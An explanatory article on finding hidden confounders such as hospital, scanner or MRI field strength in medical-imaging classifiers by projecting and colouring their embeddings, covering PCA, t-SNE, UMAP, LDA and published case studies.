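# Detecting hidden confounders in machine-learning models by projecting their embeddings

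## What is a hidden confounder, and why can a model with high test accuracy have one?

A machine-learning model can learn any pattern in its training examples that helps it reach the right answers, including patterns that have nothing to do with the question. If one hospital supplied most of the images of sick patients in a collection, a model can do well on that collection by recognising the hospital. The hospital is then a confounder, and it is hidden if nobody recorded it or nobody checked whether the model was using it. Such a model tends to fail on patients from elsewhere, but the usual accuracy test doesn't reveal this because the test images come from the same collection. One way to look for the problem is to take the numbers that the model computes internally for each input, reduce them to two or three dimensions, plot them, and colour the points by hospital, scanner or any other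 recorded attribute.

### The basic terms

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a brain scan, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "sick" and "healthy". Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which work in a series of steps called layers. The first layer takes the image's pixels as a list of numbers and turns it into a new list, which the next layer transforms in turn. The list a layer produces is the input's embedding at that layer, and you can think of it as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the embedding just before the output has 2,048 dimensions.

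The last step is usually simple. Write h for the embedding just before the output. The network computes

s = w·h + b,

a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. This s is the score for "sick". The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it to a probability (people call that a score too), and the classifier answers "sick" when the probability exceeds one half. Whatever makes the network treat two scans differently has to pass through h, which is why researchers look there.

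A probe is a second, much simpler classifier, usually linear, trained on the embeddings to predict some variable. To probe for the scanner, a researcher leaves the network unchanged, computes embeddings for a thousand scans, fits a linear rule that predicts the scanner from them, and tests the rule on new scans. If the rule does clearly better than guessing, the embeddings encode the scanner. This doesn't show whether the network uses the scanner, that is, whether the scanner affects its score.

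A nuisance variable is a property of the input that should not decide the answer, such as the scanner, the hospital or the stain on a tissue slide. Many nuisance variables are harmless. One is a confounder when it is associated with the label in the data, a model can read it from the input, and the association may not hold where the model will be used. *Identifying confounders in deep-learning-based model predictions using DeepRepViz* (Rane, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines the term in much the same way, as a variable that the input encodes and that is associated with the outcome, where relying on it keeps the model from generalising to its intended application.

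Brain scans, at least, easily meet the condition about readability. In the study *Image encoded biological and non biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, networks identified which site had produced an MRI scan with 85% accuracy. Evening out the brightness of the images beforehand did not change this accuracy. It was still 54% when the networks used maps of how each brain had to be deformed to fit a template, which discard most of the image's appearance.

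A confounder can be hidden even when the data includes a record of it. Rane and colleagues note that neuroimaging researchers generally choose two to five variables to control for, such as age, sex, intracranial volume, education and socio-economic status. That list does not include the scanner, although the scan file often records its details.

### Two hospitals

A collection of 1,000 images might come from two hospitals, with 500 from each. Hospital A's images come from 450 sick patients and 50 healthy ones, while hospital B's come from 50 sick patients and 450 healthy ones. This could happen if A is a specialist centre and B runs a screening programme. A rule could then ignore the patient and answer "sick" for every image from A and "healthy" for every image from B.

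The rule is right about 450 images from A and 450 from B, so its accuracy is 90%. This figure depends entirely on the mix of patients. If the hospitals send equal numbers of images, and a and b are the shares of A's and B's patients who are sick, the rule's accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2.

| Test set | Sick at A | Sick at B | Right at A | Right at B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the collection | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 450 | 450 | 90% |
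| Half of each hospital's patients sick | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Proportions reversed | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 50 | 50 | 10% |

The middle row shows a balanced test set, where the nuisance variable is unrelated to the label. The rule does no better than chance on this set, and far worse than chance when the proportions are reversed.

Standard practice is to shuffle the collection, train on most of it and test on the rest. If the test portion is 200 images, it will include about 100 from each hospital, with about 90 sick patients among A's and 10 among B's. The rule will score roughly 90% again, within a few points. A random split is good at catching a model that has memorised its training examples, but the hospital rule also works on images the model has never seen, so long as they come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions, which a random split guarantees.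 Repeating the shuffle many times doesn't help, and a larger collection with the same make-up only gives a more precise estimate of the 90%.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test splits often contain the same misleading associations as the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout model selection. As a result, a developer who keeps the candidate model with the best validation accuracy may be keeping the one that relies most on the hospital.

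A well-trained model may do no better than the crude rule, even though the disease leaves its own marks on the image. Suppose that the visible signs of disease are correct 80% of the time at both hospitals. An image from A starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "sick". If the image looks healthy, the odds fall by a factor of four, to 9 to 4, which is still a 69% chance of sickness. By the same calculation, an image from B that looks sick has only a 31% chance of being so. A model that weighed both clues perfectly would therefore give the same answers as the rule that uses only the hospital. The signs of disease would change its score but never its answer. The problem can appear even when nothing goes wrong in training, because following the hospital is the most accurate strategy on this collection. Delzer and Bender also describe a simplicity bias in real networks, which tend to rely on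 cues that are easy to fit when several cues predict the label. A hospital's stamp in the corner of an image is easier to fit than a faint lesion.

The rule is wrong for every healthy patient at A and every sick patient at B, but these patients make up only a tenth of the data, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. The test set can reveal this pattern if there is a record of each image's hospital and someone sorts the errors by hospital, but often nobody does. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues screened 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 for their review, *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for this kind of failure nor report on it.

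### A real case: the strength of the magnet

MRI scanners differ in magnetic field strength, commonly 1.5 or 3 tesla, and a stronger magnet should give a cleaner image. *MRI Field Strength Predicts Alzheimer's Disease* (Thibeau-Sutre, Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues, 2022) showed how this difference can affect a classifier. The data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study at many sites that researchers have used extensively for predicting Alzheimer's.

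In a later account of the case, Rane and colleagues (2023) report that most of the people who developed Alzheimer's were scanned at 3 tesla and most of the controls at 1.5 tesla, and that the network used field strength as a stand-in for the disease. *DeepRepViz*, another later paper from the same group (Rane, Kim and colleagues), goes further and describes a model that put every participant with a 3-tesla scan in the high-risk group.

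Some of this story may be wrong. The abstract of *MRI field strength predicts Alzheimer's disease* claims only that ignoring field strength can bias the performance of deep-learning prediction. It also describes a different task. ADNI's users commonly try to predict which prodromal patients, people with early symptoms but no dementia yet, will progress to dementia. That task compares patients who get worse with patients who stay stable, not with healthy controls. The abstract doesn't link either field strength to either group.

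In three comparisons from published breakdowns of ADNI, a larger share of the sicker group was scanned at 1.5 tesla, the weaker field strength, which is the opposite of what the later account describes. *Feature robustness and sex differences in MRI-based Alzheimer's detection* (2022) lists 72% of the progressing patients at 1.5 tesla, against 47% of the stable ones. In the same dataset, 52% of people with Alzheimer's had a 1.5-tesla scan, against 34% of healthy controls. *PANDA* (2026), which uses a different selection of 1,021 ADNI participants, gives 40.1% for the Alzheimer's group, and its totals imply about 21% for the controls. It also warns that field strength can act as a systematic confound. These figures make the direction in the later account doubtful but don't refute it, because Thibeau-Sutre's team may have drawn a subset with the opposite pattern. Field strength and diagnosis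 are still associated in ADNI, and a network trained without accounting for this can produce biased results.

The association probably comes from how the study grew. According to *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (2018), most participants in ADNI's first phase had 1.5-tesla scans, while the next phases used 3-tesla machines. If the phases also recruited patients and controls in different proportions, field strength will correlate with diagnosis even though it doesn't cause dementia.

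Applied to the counts in *Feature robustness*, the rule "1.5 tesla means the patient will progress" is right about 184 of the 254 progressing patients and 138 of the 260 stable ones. The average of those two success rates, called balanced accuracy, is 63%. *Reproducible evaluation* reports balanced accuracies between 60% and 71% on the same task, though with a different selection of patients, for a linear classifier that uses brain anatomy. A developer who pooled all the scans and got 63% could not tell from that number whether the model had learned anything from brain anatomy.

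*Reproducible evaluation* avoids this problem by reporting results separately for the 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla scans. Within either group, a rule based only on field strength gives everyone the same answer and scores exactly 50%. The classifier scored above 50% in both groups, so it was using something besides field strength. The margin was large when it separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people (84% to 88%) and much smaller when it predicted progression.

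### Confounder or mediator?

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of the image and the label. Age is a confounder in Alzheimer's disease because brains shrink as people get older, and older people are also more likely to have the disease. Rane and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's in everyone above a certain age, which would be clinically worthless however well it did on a sample with young controls.

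Hospital and field strength fit the strict definition less neatly, because neither causes dementia. An earlier factor, such as a referral pattern or the phase of a study, determines both which scanner takes the image and how many of the patients are sick, and the scanner is only a proxy for it. The distinction hardly matters to someone checking a classifier, because the model fails in the same way. The looser definition, which requires only an unreliable association that the model can detect, is therefore more useful in practice.

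A mediator differs from a confounder because it lies on the causal path between the label and the image. For example, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, and the shrinkage is visible in the scan, so a model that uses hippocampus size to predict the disease is using a legitimate signal. But a confounder and a mediator can be indistinguishable in the model's embeddings, because both correlate with the label and the embeddings encode both.

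Whether a variable counts as a confounder can depend on what the model is for. Rane and colleagues trained a network to predict sex from structural MRI, using data from 12,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They checked the network's last layer for eight recorded variables and found only total brain volume. Men have larger brains on average, so sex affects volume and volume affects the image. Volume is therefore a legitimate clue for someone who wants to catch clerical errors in the "sex" column of a database. But the model wouldn't tell a neuroscientist whether male and female brains differ in their organisation, because its predictions reflect brain size. Rane and colleagues therefore leave open whether brain volume is a confounder or an explanation, writing that it depends on the research question and on what causes what.

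If a researcher overlooks a confounder, the model may not work on data from other sources. But correcting for a variable that is not a confounder can introduce an artificial bias into the data, as Rane and colleagues warn. For example, removing hippocampal volume from an Alzheimer's classifier would remove much of the disease signal. A plot cannot determine whether a variable is a confounder, so it makes sense to decide which information the model should be allowed to use before looking at a plot.

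### Related terms, and the idea of the check

Several research communities work on this problem under different names, and Delzer and Bender complain that they rarely cite one another. A spurious correlation is a fact about the data, such as images from hospital A mostly showing sick patients. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model bases on such a correlation. The Clever Hans effect is the result, a model that gets the right answers from the wrong evidence. It is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender mention a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, and networks that "detected" cancer from how particular laboratories stained their samples. A batch effect, a term from laboratory biology, is a systematic difference between groups of samples processed on different days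 or with different machines or chemicals. Batch is only a nuisance variable if every batch has the same share of sick patients, but it becomes a confounder when it is correlated with the diagnosis.

Researchers can check for this by examining the embedding h. The score depends only on h, so if the model relies on the hospital, h must contain information about it. Images from A will then tend to lie in one region of the embedding space and images from B in another. The space has 2,048 dimensions, too many to plot, but a projection reduces them to two or three. DeepRepViz, a tool built by Rane and colleagues, lets users colour the projected points by one recorded variable at a time. If the embeddings vary with a nuisance variable, the plot may show it.

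A projection may not reveal a confounder, partly because flattening so many dimensions loses a lot of information, and partly because a strong confounder is hard to tell from the label by eye. In the two-hospital example, hospital and diagnosis agree for 900 of the 1,000 images, so colouring the points by either would give nearly the same picture. The other 100 images are the informative ones. If the healthy patients from hospital A lie among A's sick patients and far from hospital B's healthy patients, the embeddings group patients by hospital rather than by diagnosis.

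## How are a model's embeddings turned into a picture?

To plot a model's embeddings, a researcher feeds the model inputs that it did not train on, picks a layer, records that layer's embedding of each input, projects the embeddings to two or three dimensions, and colours the points by one variable after another. Plots of the same model can suggest different conclusions, most often because they use different layers or projections.

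### Choosing the inputs

Training pushes apart the embeddings of images with different labels, and a large network can partly do this by memorising the images. A plot of the training images may therefore show two separate groups, sick and healthy, even if the network has learned nothing that carries over to new patients. Plotting held-out images avoids this problem. If a patient has several images, they all have to be on the same side of the split, or the held-out set will contain near-copies of training images.

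Plotting one point per patient also helps, because closely related inputs can form separate clusters. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) plots genetic data from 3,450 people. One common projection, t-SNE, produced several tiny clusters that were each a single family.

The mix of inputs matters too. In the two-hospital example, the informative images are those of healthy patients from hospital A and sick patients from hospital B. A random test set of 200 contains only about ten of each, which are easy to overlook in a plot. A researcher who has more held-out images of these two kinds should add them. The plot will then overstate how common they are, but this is acceptable because its purpose is to show where each kind lies.

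### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually project h, the last embedding before the output, because the model computes its score from h alone. Rane and colleagues add that the step from h to the prediction is linear, so if the scanner influences the prediction, a linear rule should be able to identify the scanner from h.

A plot of an earlier layer can look different from a plot of h. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so information about the input that is lost in one layer cannot reappear in a later one. Images may therefore cluster clearly by scanner in an early layer but show no trace of the scanner in h. Plotting only the early layer would show that the images differ by scanner, which is often true of MRI anyway, but would reveal very little about the classifier's answers. An early layer is worth plotting to see how far into the network the scanner remains visible,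 or if its embeddings will be reused for another task.

Some layers produce a separate list of numbers for each position in a grid. In an image network such as ResNet-50, the last stage before h produces 2,048 numbers at each position of a 7 by 7 grid for an image of the standard size, and the network averages over the 49 positions to get h. A researcher who plots an earlier layer has to do similar averaging, which can weaken the effect of a local mark. If a hospital's stamp affects only one of 49 positions, the average keeps one forty-ninth of the effect.

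Foundation models, large models whose embeddings people reuse for many tasks, require a similar decision. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) extracted one vector per person from two models of functional MRI, a type of scan that records brain activity over time. BrainLM takes the average signal from each of 424 brain regions and has an extra summary slot, so they used the final numbers in that slot. SwiFT processes a scan in several time windows, so they averaged the embeddings of all the windows. They used both models as they were, without further training on any diagnosis. A plot of these vectors shows the input a later classifier would get, but it can't show what the classifier would do with that input, because no classifier has been trained yet.

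### Scaling the vectors

Most projections start from distances between vectors, and distances depend on units. De Bodt and colleagues warn that measuring one feature in millimetres instead of metres can strongly change the shape of the data. The coordinates of an embedding have no units, but some vary much more than others and will dominate the plot.

One common remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. This can bring out a faint pattern, but it also inflates coordinates that contain only noise. For the last layer, it may make sense to leave the values unscaled, because the classifier applies its weights to the raw values. However, a raw coordinate that varies little can still matter a lot to the score if its weight is large. Another option is cosine distance, which compares the vectors' directions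 and ignores their lengths. This makes sense if length reflects something irrelevant, such as the overall brightness of the image. Trying more than one of these options takes little effort, and a pattern that appears under only one scaling is suspect.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they spread out most, and so on. Put the n embeddings in the rows of a matrix X and subtract each column's mean. The covariance matrix is then

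C = XᵀX / (n − 1).

The principal directions are the unit vectors v that satisfy

Cv = λv,

and λ is the variance of the points along v. To plot an embedding h, take the two directions with the largest λ and compute v₁·(h − h̄) and v₂·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the mean embedding. The share of the total variance that a direction accounts for is its λ divided by the sum of all of them.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The hospital moves the first by plus or minus 3 (plus for A, minus for B), and disease moves the second by plus or minus 1. Half of each hospital's patients are sick, so hospital and disease are independent. The first coordinate has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is zero. The first principal component is therefore the hospital coordinate, which accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variance. PCA uses no labels, and it puts the hospital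 first only because the hospital moves the points further. If the researcher standardises the coordinates beforehand, the variance is 1 in every direction, so PCA can't rank one direction above another.

In the collection from the first section, hospital and disease are far from independent, because they agree for 900 of the 1,000 images. The covariance rises from 0 to 2.4, the first component tilts about 15 degrees from the hospital axis towards the disease axis, and its share of the variance rises to 97%. The four kinds of patient land here:

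| Patients | Number | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 450 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 50 | 2.62 | −1.76 |
| Sick, hospital B | 50 | −2.62 | 1.76 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 450 | −3.16 | −0.16 |

The healthy patients from A are 2 units from A's sick patients and 6 units from B's healthy ones. A two-dimensional plot can show these distances exactly because the example has only two dimensions.

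Real embeddings have many more than two dimensions, so a flat plot can leave out most of the variation. De Bodt and colleagues report that the first two principal components covered 49% of the variance in a dataset of mouse brain cells, but only 6.6% in embeddings of Wikipedia paragraphs and 5.8% in a genetic dataset. They recommend labeling each axis with its share of the variance and looking at later components too. In the genetic dataset, some groups overlapped in the first two components but separated in the third.

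A direction with large variance may also be irrelevant to the question at hand. In *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020) show a synthetic dataset in which the first component separates the two classes least. This can help someone looking for confounders, since a scanner that shifts the whole image may well produce more variance than a small lesion, although this isn't guaranteed.

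PCA always gives the same picture for the same data, apart from possible mirror images, and the same formula can add a new patient to an existing plot. It is also a common first step before the methods below. De Bodt and colleagues reduced their cell data from tens of thousands of measurements to 50 components before applying anything else. Any pattern outside the retained components is missing from every later plot.

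### t-SNE

On the Wikipedia paragraphs, PCA gave a fuzzy cloud, while the nonlinear methods t-SNE and UMAP gave many clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics. De Bodt and colleagues explain that distances between points in many dimensions tend to be similar, and no flat picture can reproduce hundreds of thousands of nearly equal distances. t-SNE and UMAP mainly keep each point near its closest neighbours and do not preserve most other distances.

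t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the algorithm in a form that is easy to follow. It begins by turning distances into affinities, numbers that express how likely one point is to be a neighbour of another. For embeddings hᵢ and hⱼ,

p(j|i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

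where the sum runs over every point k other than i. The affinities of point i to all the others add up to 1. With σᵢ = 1 and only two other points, at distances 1 and 2, the affinities are 0.82 and 0.18.

The width σᵢ differs from point to point, and a setting called the perplexity determines it. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ until the entropy of the affinities, −Σ p log₂ p, equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. If a point divided its affinity equally among 30 neighbours and gave none to the rest, its perplexity would be exactly 30, so the setting works roughly as a number of neighbours. In the small example above it is about 1.6. A point in a crowded region gets a narrow σᵢ and a point in a sparse region gets a wide one. Averaging the two directions makes the affinities symmetric:

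pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

Next, t-SNE gives each input a position y in the plane and computes affinities there with a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs of distinct points. This is a t-distribution, which gives the method its initial. It has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off slowly with distance. The reason for using it is lack of room. A point in 2,048 dimensions can have hundreds of neighbours that are all equally far from one another, but in a plane at most three points can be. Leaving aside the denominators, two embeddings at distance 3 with σ = 1 have an affinity of exp(−4.5), or 0.011, and the heavy-tailed formula reaches that value only when the plotted points are 9.4 apart. For embeddings at distance 1, the matching distance on the plot is 0.8. Near pairs move slightly closer and moderately distant pairs move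 much further away, which is part of the reason why t-SNE plots tend to break up into islands.

Finally, the algorithm moves the points to make the two sets of affinities as similar as possible. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to this sum, so the sum heavily penalises placing neighbours far apart. A pair with a tiny p adds almost nothing by itself, wherever its points are placed. Unrelated points stay apart mainly because the q values must add up to 1, so any q given to unrelated pairs leaves less for real neighbours.

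Because no formula gives the best arrangement directly, t-SNE starts from initial positions and adjusts them until small steps no longer improve them. Implementations usually begin with a phase called early exaggeration, which temporarily multiplies the attraction between neighbours so that groups can form before the repulsion spreads them out. Different starting positions can lead to different final pictures, and they particularly affect where whole clusters end up relative to one another, which the objective barely constrains. Starting from the first two principal components rather than random positions at least bases the overall layout on the data. It also makes sense to run t-SNE several times, with different starting positions and perplexities, before interpreting the result.

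### UMAP

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) starts from a graph. It connects every point to its k nearest neighbours and gives each connection a similarity. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, write the similarity from point i to its neighbour j as

μ(i→j) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − dᵢ) / σᵢ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points and dᵢ is the distance from i to its closest neighbour. The closest neighbour therefore always gets a similarity of 1, however far away it is. UMAP picks σᵢ so that the k similarities add up to log₂ k, and all points outside the k neighbours get zero. It then combines the two directions as

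μᵢⱼ = μ(i→j) + μ(j→i) − μ(i→j) μ(j→i).

For example, similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 combine to 0.7.

In the plane, the similarity of two points at distance d is ν = 1/(1 + a·d²ᵇ), where a and b are constants that control how tightly points can pack. UMAP's original description has it minimise, up to a constant factor, the cross-entropy

−Σ [μᵢⱼ log νᵢⱼ + (1 − μᵢⱼ) log(1 − νᵢⱼ)].

The μ log ν term pulls neighbours together, and the other term pushes apart points that aren't neighbours. Almost all pairs are non-neighbours, so calculating every push would take too long on a large dataset. UMAP samples pairs instead. It picks a connection, with a probability that depends on the similarity of the two points it joins, and pulls those points together. It then picks m points at random and pushes one of the two connected points away from them.

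This shortcut changes what UMAP optimises. Damrich and Hamprecht calculated the average effect of the sampling and found that attraction keeps its intended weight, but the weight of the repulsion between two points drops from 1 − μᵢⱼ, which is nearly 1 for most pairs, to about m·log₂(k)/n. With n = 10,000 points, k = 15 and m = 5, the repulsion is about 500 times weaker than the published formula implies. To get a proper loss function, they had to alter the updates slightly, which made no visible difference to the plots.

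They also checked this on 1,000 points scattered evenly over a flat ring. These points were already two-dimensional, so UMAP had nothing to reduce, and the run began from the correct positions. UMAP still squeezed the ring's width almost to a line. By the published formula, the result had a loss of about 70,000, whereas placing all the points infinitely far apart would have given about 63,000. An algorithm that minimised the published loss would not have stopped there. In another test, on cells from a roundworm, they inverted the nonzero similarities, making strong connections weak and weak ones strong, and got much the same picture. UMAP's output seems to depend mostly on which points are neighbours, and hardly at all on the similarities it is designed to calculate between them.

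UMAP can still help find confounders, since the main question is often whether images from the same hospital are neighbours. But the algorithm itself may cause much of the tightness of a cluster in a UMAP plot. De Bodt and colleagues describe UMAP and t-SNE as two settings of one general method, with UMAP using stronger attraction and so producing more compact clusters. UMAP's reputation for better overall layouts may come from its starting positions, which it normally takes from the neighbour graph. Damrich and Hamprecht cite earlier work by Kobak and Linderman in which t-SNE captured more of the overall structure when it started in a similar way.

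### Linear discriminant analysis and other supervised projections

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, as described here, never use the hospital or the diagnosis. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does. It looks for directions v that maximise

(vᵀBv) / (vᵀWv),

where B measures how far apart the group means are and W measures the spread within the groups. This makes LDA good at finding a hospital effect that is too small to show up in the first few principal components. But if a researcher gives LDA the hospital labels and then colours the plot by hospital, separation is what the method was built to produce, and it can produce it from noise.

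Suppose each of 200 held-out images has an embedding h of 2,048 numbers. Finding a direction v and a constant c such that v·h + c equals 1 for every image from hospital A and −1 for every image from hospital B means solving 200 equations in 2,049 unknowns, which almost certainly have a solution. Along that direction, all the images from each hospital land on a single point. The same would be true if the images had been assigned to the hospitals at random.

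Ruiz-Perez and colleagues demonstrated the effect with PLS-DA, a related method that looks for directions with a high covariance between the data and the labels. They generated random points, labelled them at random, and varied the ratio from two samples per feature to 200 features per sample. Once there were at least two features per sample, PLS-DA readily found a perfect separation. When they fitted it to part of the data and tested it on the rest, its error rate stayed between 0.48 and 0.53 at every ratio, no better than guessing. They did not test LDA on these points, but the equations above apply to it just as well.

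Colouring the plot by a variable other than the one given to LDA only partly solves the problem. In the two-hospital collection, an LDA axis that separates sick from healthy purely by overfitting will also put 90% of hospital A's images on the sick side.

A better safeguard is to fit the directions on half of the points and plot only the other half. Another is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times, refits each time, and compares the real separation with the shuffled ones. *From Samples to Insights into Metabolism* recommends this test for supervised plots in chemistry. Reducing the number of dimensions first also helps. Tao and colleagues used PCA to cut their embeddings to 20 components before LDA, and one of their datasets, ADHD-200, has 760 participants, so there was far less room to fit noise. Their ordinary PCA plots of the same embeddings are more convincing evidence,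 because they show clusters by site without using the site labels.

### Colouring the points

Once the points are placed, their positions should stay fixed while the colours change. The researcher colours the points by label, then by the model's prediction, then by each recorded nuisance variable, such as hospital, scanner, field strength and scan date. De Bodt and colleagues suggest colouring by variables such as the site and date of collection and measures of sample quality, because this can expose batch effects.

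Colouring by label alone is risky because the result is easy to accept without further checks. In the table above, one cloud is 90% sick and the other is 90% healthy, which looks like a model that has learned to recognise the disease. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that researchers most often used projections for confirmation, taking visible separation of known groups as evidence that their data was good. Some researchers, especially in biology, checked the layout against a known grouping and then recoloured the same view by other variables, which is also necessary when searching for confounders.

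Colouring the points by prediction is useful because predictions can differ from labels. If the model in the two-hospital example predicts the diagnosis from the hospital alone, the plot coloured by prediction will match the plot coloured by hospital at all 1,000 points and differ from the plot coloured by label at 100. Those 100 points are the model's errors, and they appear on their own hospital's side of the plot, near patients with the opposite diagnosis.

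The researcher then needs to repeat the same colouring within each class. Among the 500 sick patients, the 450 from A are at 3.16 on the first component and the 50 from B are at −2.62. All of them have the disease, so the disease can't explain the gap. To look at one class, the researcher can hide the other in the existing plot or rerun the projection on that class alone. Rerunning it can reveal smaller differences that the contrast between the classes had obscured, but the new positions can't be compared with the old ones.

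The way a plot is drawn can hide important points. If the software draws hospital A's 450 sick patients after its 50 healthy ones, it may cover the healthy ones completely. De Bodt and colleagues suggest using small, partly transparent points, drawn either in random order or with the largest groups first. They also advise using the same scale on both axes, which plotting software usually doesn't do by default, and removing the tick marks from t-SNE and UMAP plots, because their axes have no meaning. If colour shows a continuous variable such as age, equal differences in age should look like equal differences in colour.

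A paper should give enough detail for someone else to redraw the picture. Cashman and colleagues found that most papers named their software but not optional settings such as the perplexity, so a reader can't tell whether the authors tried several settings and kept the most flattering. For a confounder check, the paper should also state which layer the embeddings came from, how they were scaled, and which variables were used to colour the points, including those that showed no pattern.

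### A last layer with three units

Rane and colleagues avoided projection by training networks in which the embedding before the output has only three numbers. Each person is a point in three-dimensional space, and the plot shows everything that the output layer receives. With two classes, the points where the score s equals zero form a plane that separates people who get one answer from people who get the other. A screen is flat, so the user has to rotate the cloud to see it properly, but rotation doesn't distort distances.

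They used this design on brain scans from UK Biobank to distinguish chronic alcohol users from people who don't drink. Colouring the points by prediction made the plane visible as a boundary between two colours. Colouring them by sex gave a similar division, and most of the people the network classed as chronic users were men. The network predicted drinking poorly, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of how much of the outcome a model explains) of only 2.6%. The picture suggests that much of its limited predictive power came from distinguishing men from women.

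Because the narrow layer is part of the model, it can limit what the model learns. Three numbers may be too few for a difficult task with many classes, and Rane and colleagues tested the approach only on tasks with two classes or a single continuous outcome. A three-unit layer may also make a network drop a weak nuisance signal that a wider network would have kept and used, so a clean plot from a three-unit network does not prove that a 2,048-unit network trained on the same data is clean. The approach suits researchers who are willing to train and use the narrow model itself. It cannot be applied to a finished model or a foundation model whose layers are already fixed. For those, the DeepRepViz tool requires the user to first reduce the embeddings to three dimensions with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP.

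## What have such pictures shown in real models?

Biologists were colouring PCA plots by batch well before machine-learning researchers did the same with embeddings. A gene-expression experiment measures thousands of genes in each sample, so every sample is a long vector. A laboratory that processes its samples over several days can project them with PCA and colour the points by date. If the colours separate, something about the day has changed the measurements. In *Tackling the widespread and critical impact of batch effects in high-throughput data*, Leek, Scharpf and colleagues (2010) attributed such effects to laboratory conditions, reagent lots and differences between staff. They argued that batch effects are widespread and become a major problem when the batch correlates with the outcome under study. In the worst case, a laboratory runs all its tumour samples on Monday and all its healthy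 ones on Tuesday, and nothing in the data can then separate the effect of the day from that of the disease.

### Ten pathology models

Pathology laboratories differ in how they fix, cut, stain and scan tissue. The digital slides are too large for a network to process whole, so pathology foundation models compute one embedding for each small square, called a patch. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten publicly available models to find out what organises these embeddings.

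The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data from many hospitals and tissue suppliers. The team chose five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five medical centres. Each cancer comes from a different organ, so telling the cancers apart is the same task as telling the organs apart. The centres had supplied 20 of the 25 possible combinations of centre and cancer. For each combination, the team drew ten slides at random and took ten patches from each, for a total of 2,000 patches.

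This design keeps centre and cancer nearly unrelated. Someone who knew only a patch's centre could name the cancer correctly 25% of the time, no better than answering "breast" for every patch. If the embeddings group by centre, it can't be because the centre stands in for the cancer.

De Jong's team made one t-SNE layout per model and coloured it first by cancer type, then by centre. The points clustered somewhat by cancer type, but no model separated the five types completely. Complete separation may be unrealistic, because some patches don't contain enough tissue structure to identify the organ. The same points generally formed clearer groups by centre. This was most extreme in Phikon-v2, whose patches clustered almost perfectly by centre.

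t-SNE can make clusters look tighter than they are, but de Jong and colleagues also measured the effect in the full embeddings, without a projection. They took each patch's 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance and computed a robustness index,

R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer) / (number of neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts summed over all patches. If a typical patch had 30 neighbours with its own cancer and 40 from its own centre, the index would be 0.75. The table gives the index for six of the models, along with the accuracy of two probes, one trained to predict the centre and the other the cancer. (For the two Virchow models, the probes used the shorter of two versions of the embedding.)

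| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy for centre | Accuracy for cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96.0% | 75.4% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 93.2% | 72.7% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 95.7% | 78.6% |

Virchow2 was the only model with an index above 1, meaning that its patches had more neighbours with the same cancer than from the same centre. Yet a probe correctly predicted the centre for 95.7% of its patches. The two measures can give different results because distances depend on all the coordinates, whereas a probe can use any direction that reveals the centre, even one that contributes little to the distances. A t-SNE plot is more like the index than the probe because it also relies on near neighbours.

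The index can rank models on one dataset, but it makes little sense to compare values from different datasets, because the score of an embedding with no structure depends on the mix of classes and centres. In this dataset the five cancers and the five centres come in the same proportions, so two patches picked at random have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer and a 21% chance of sharing a centre. An embedding with no structure would therefore score about 1. With two equally common classes and ten equally common centres, it would score 5. Patches from the same slide also share both cancer and centre, which moves every model's index closer to 1.

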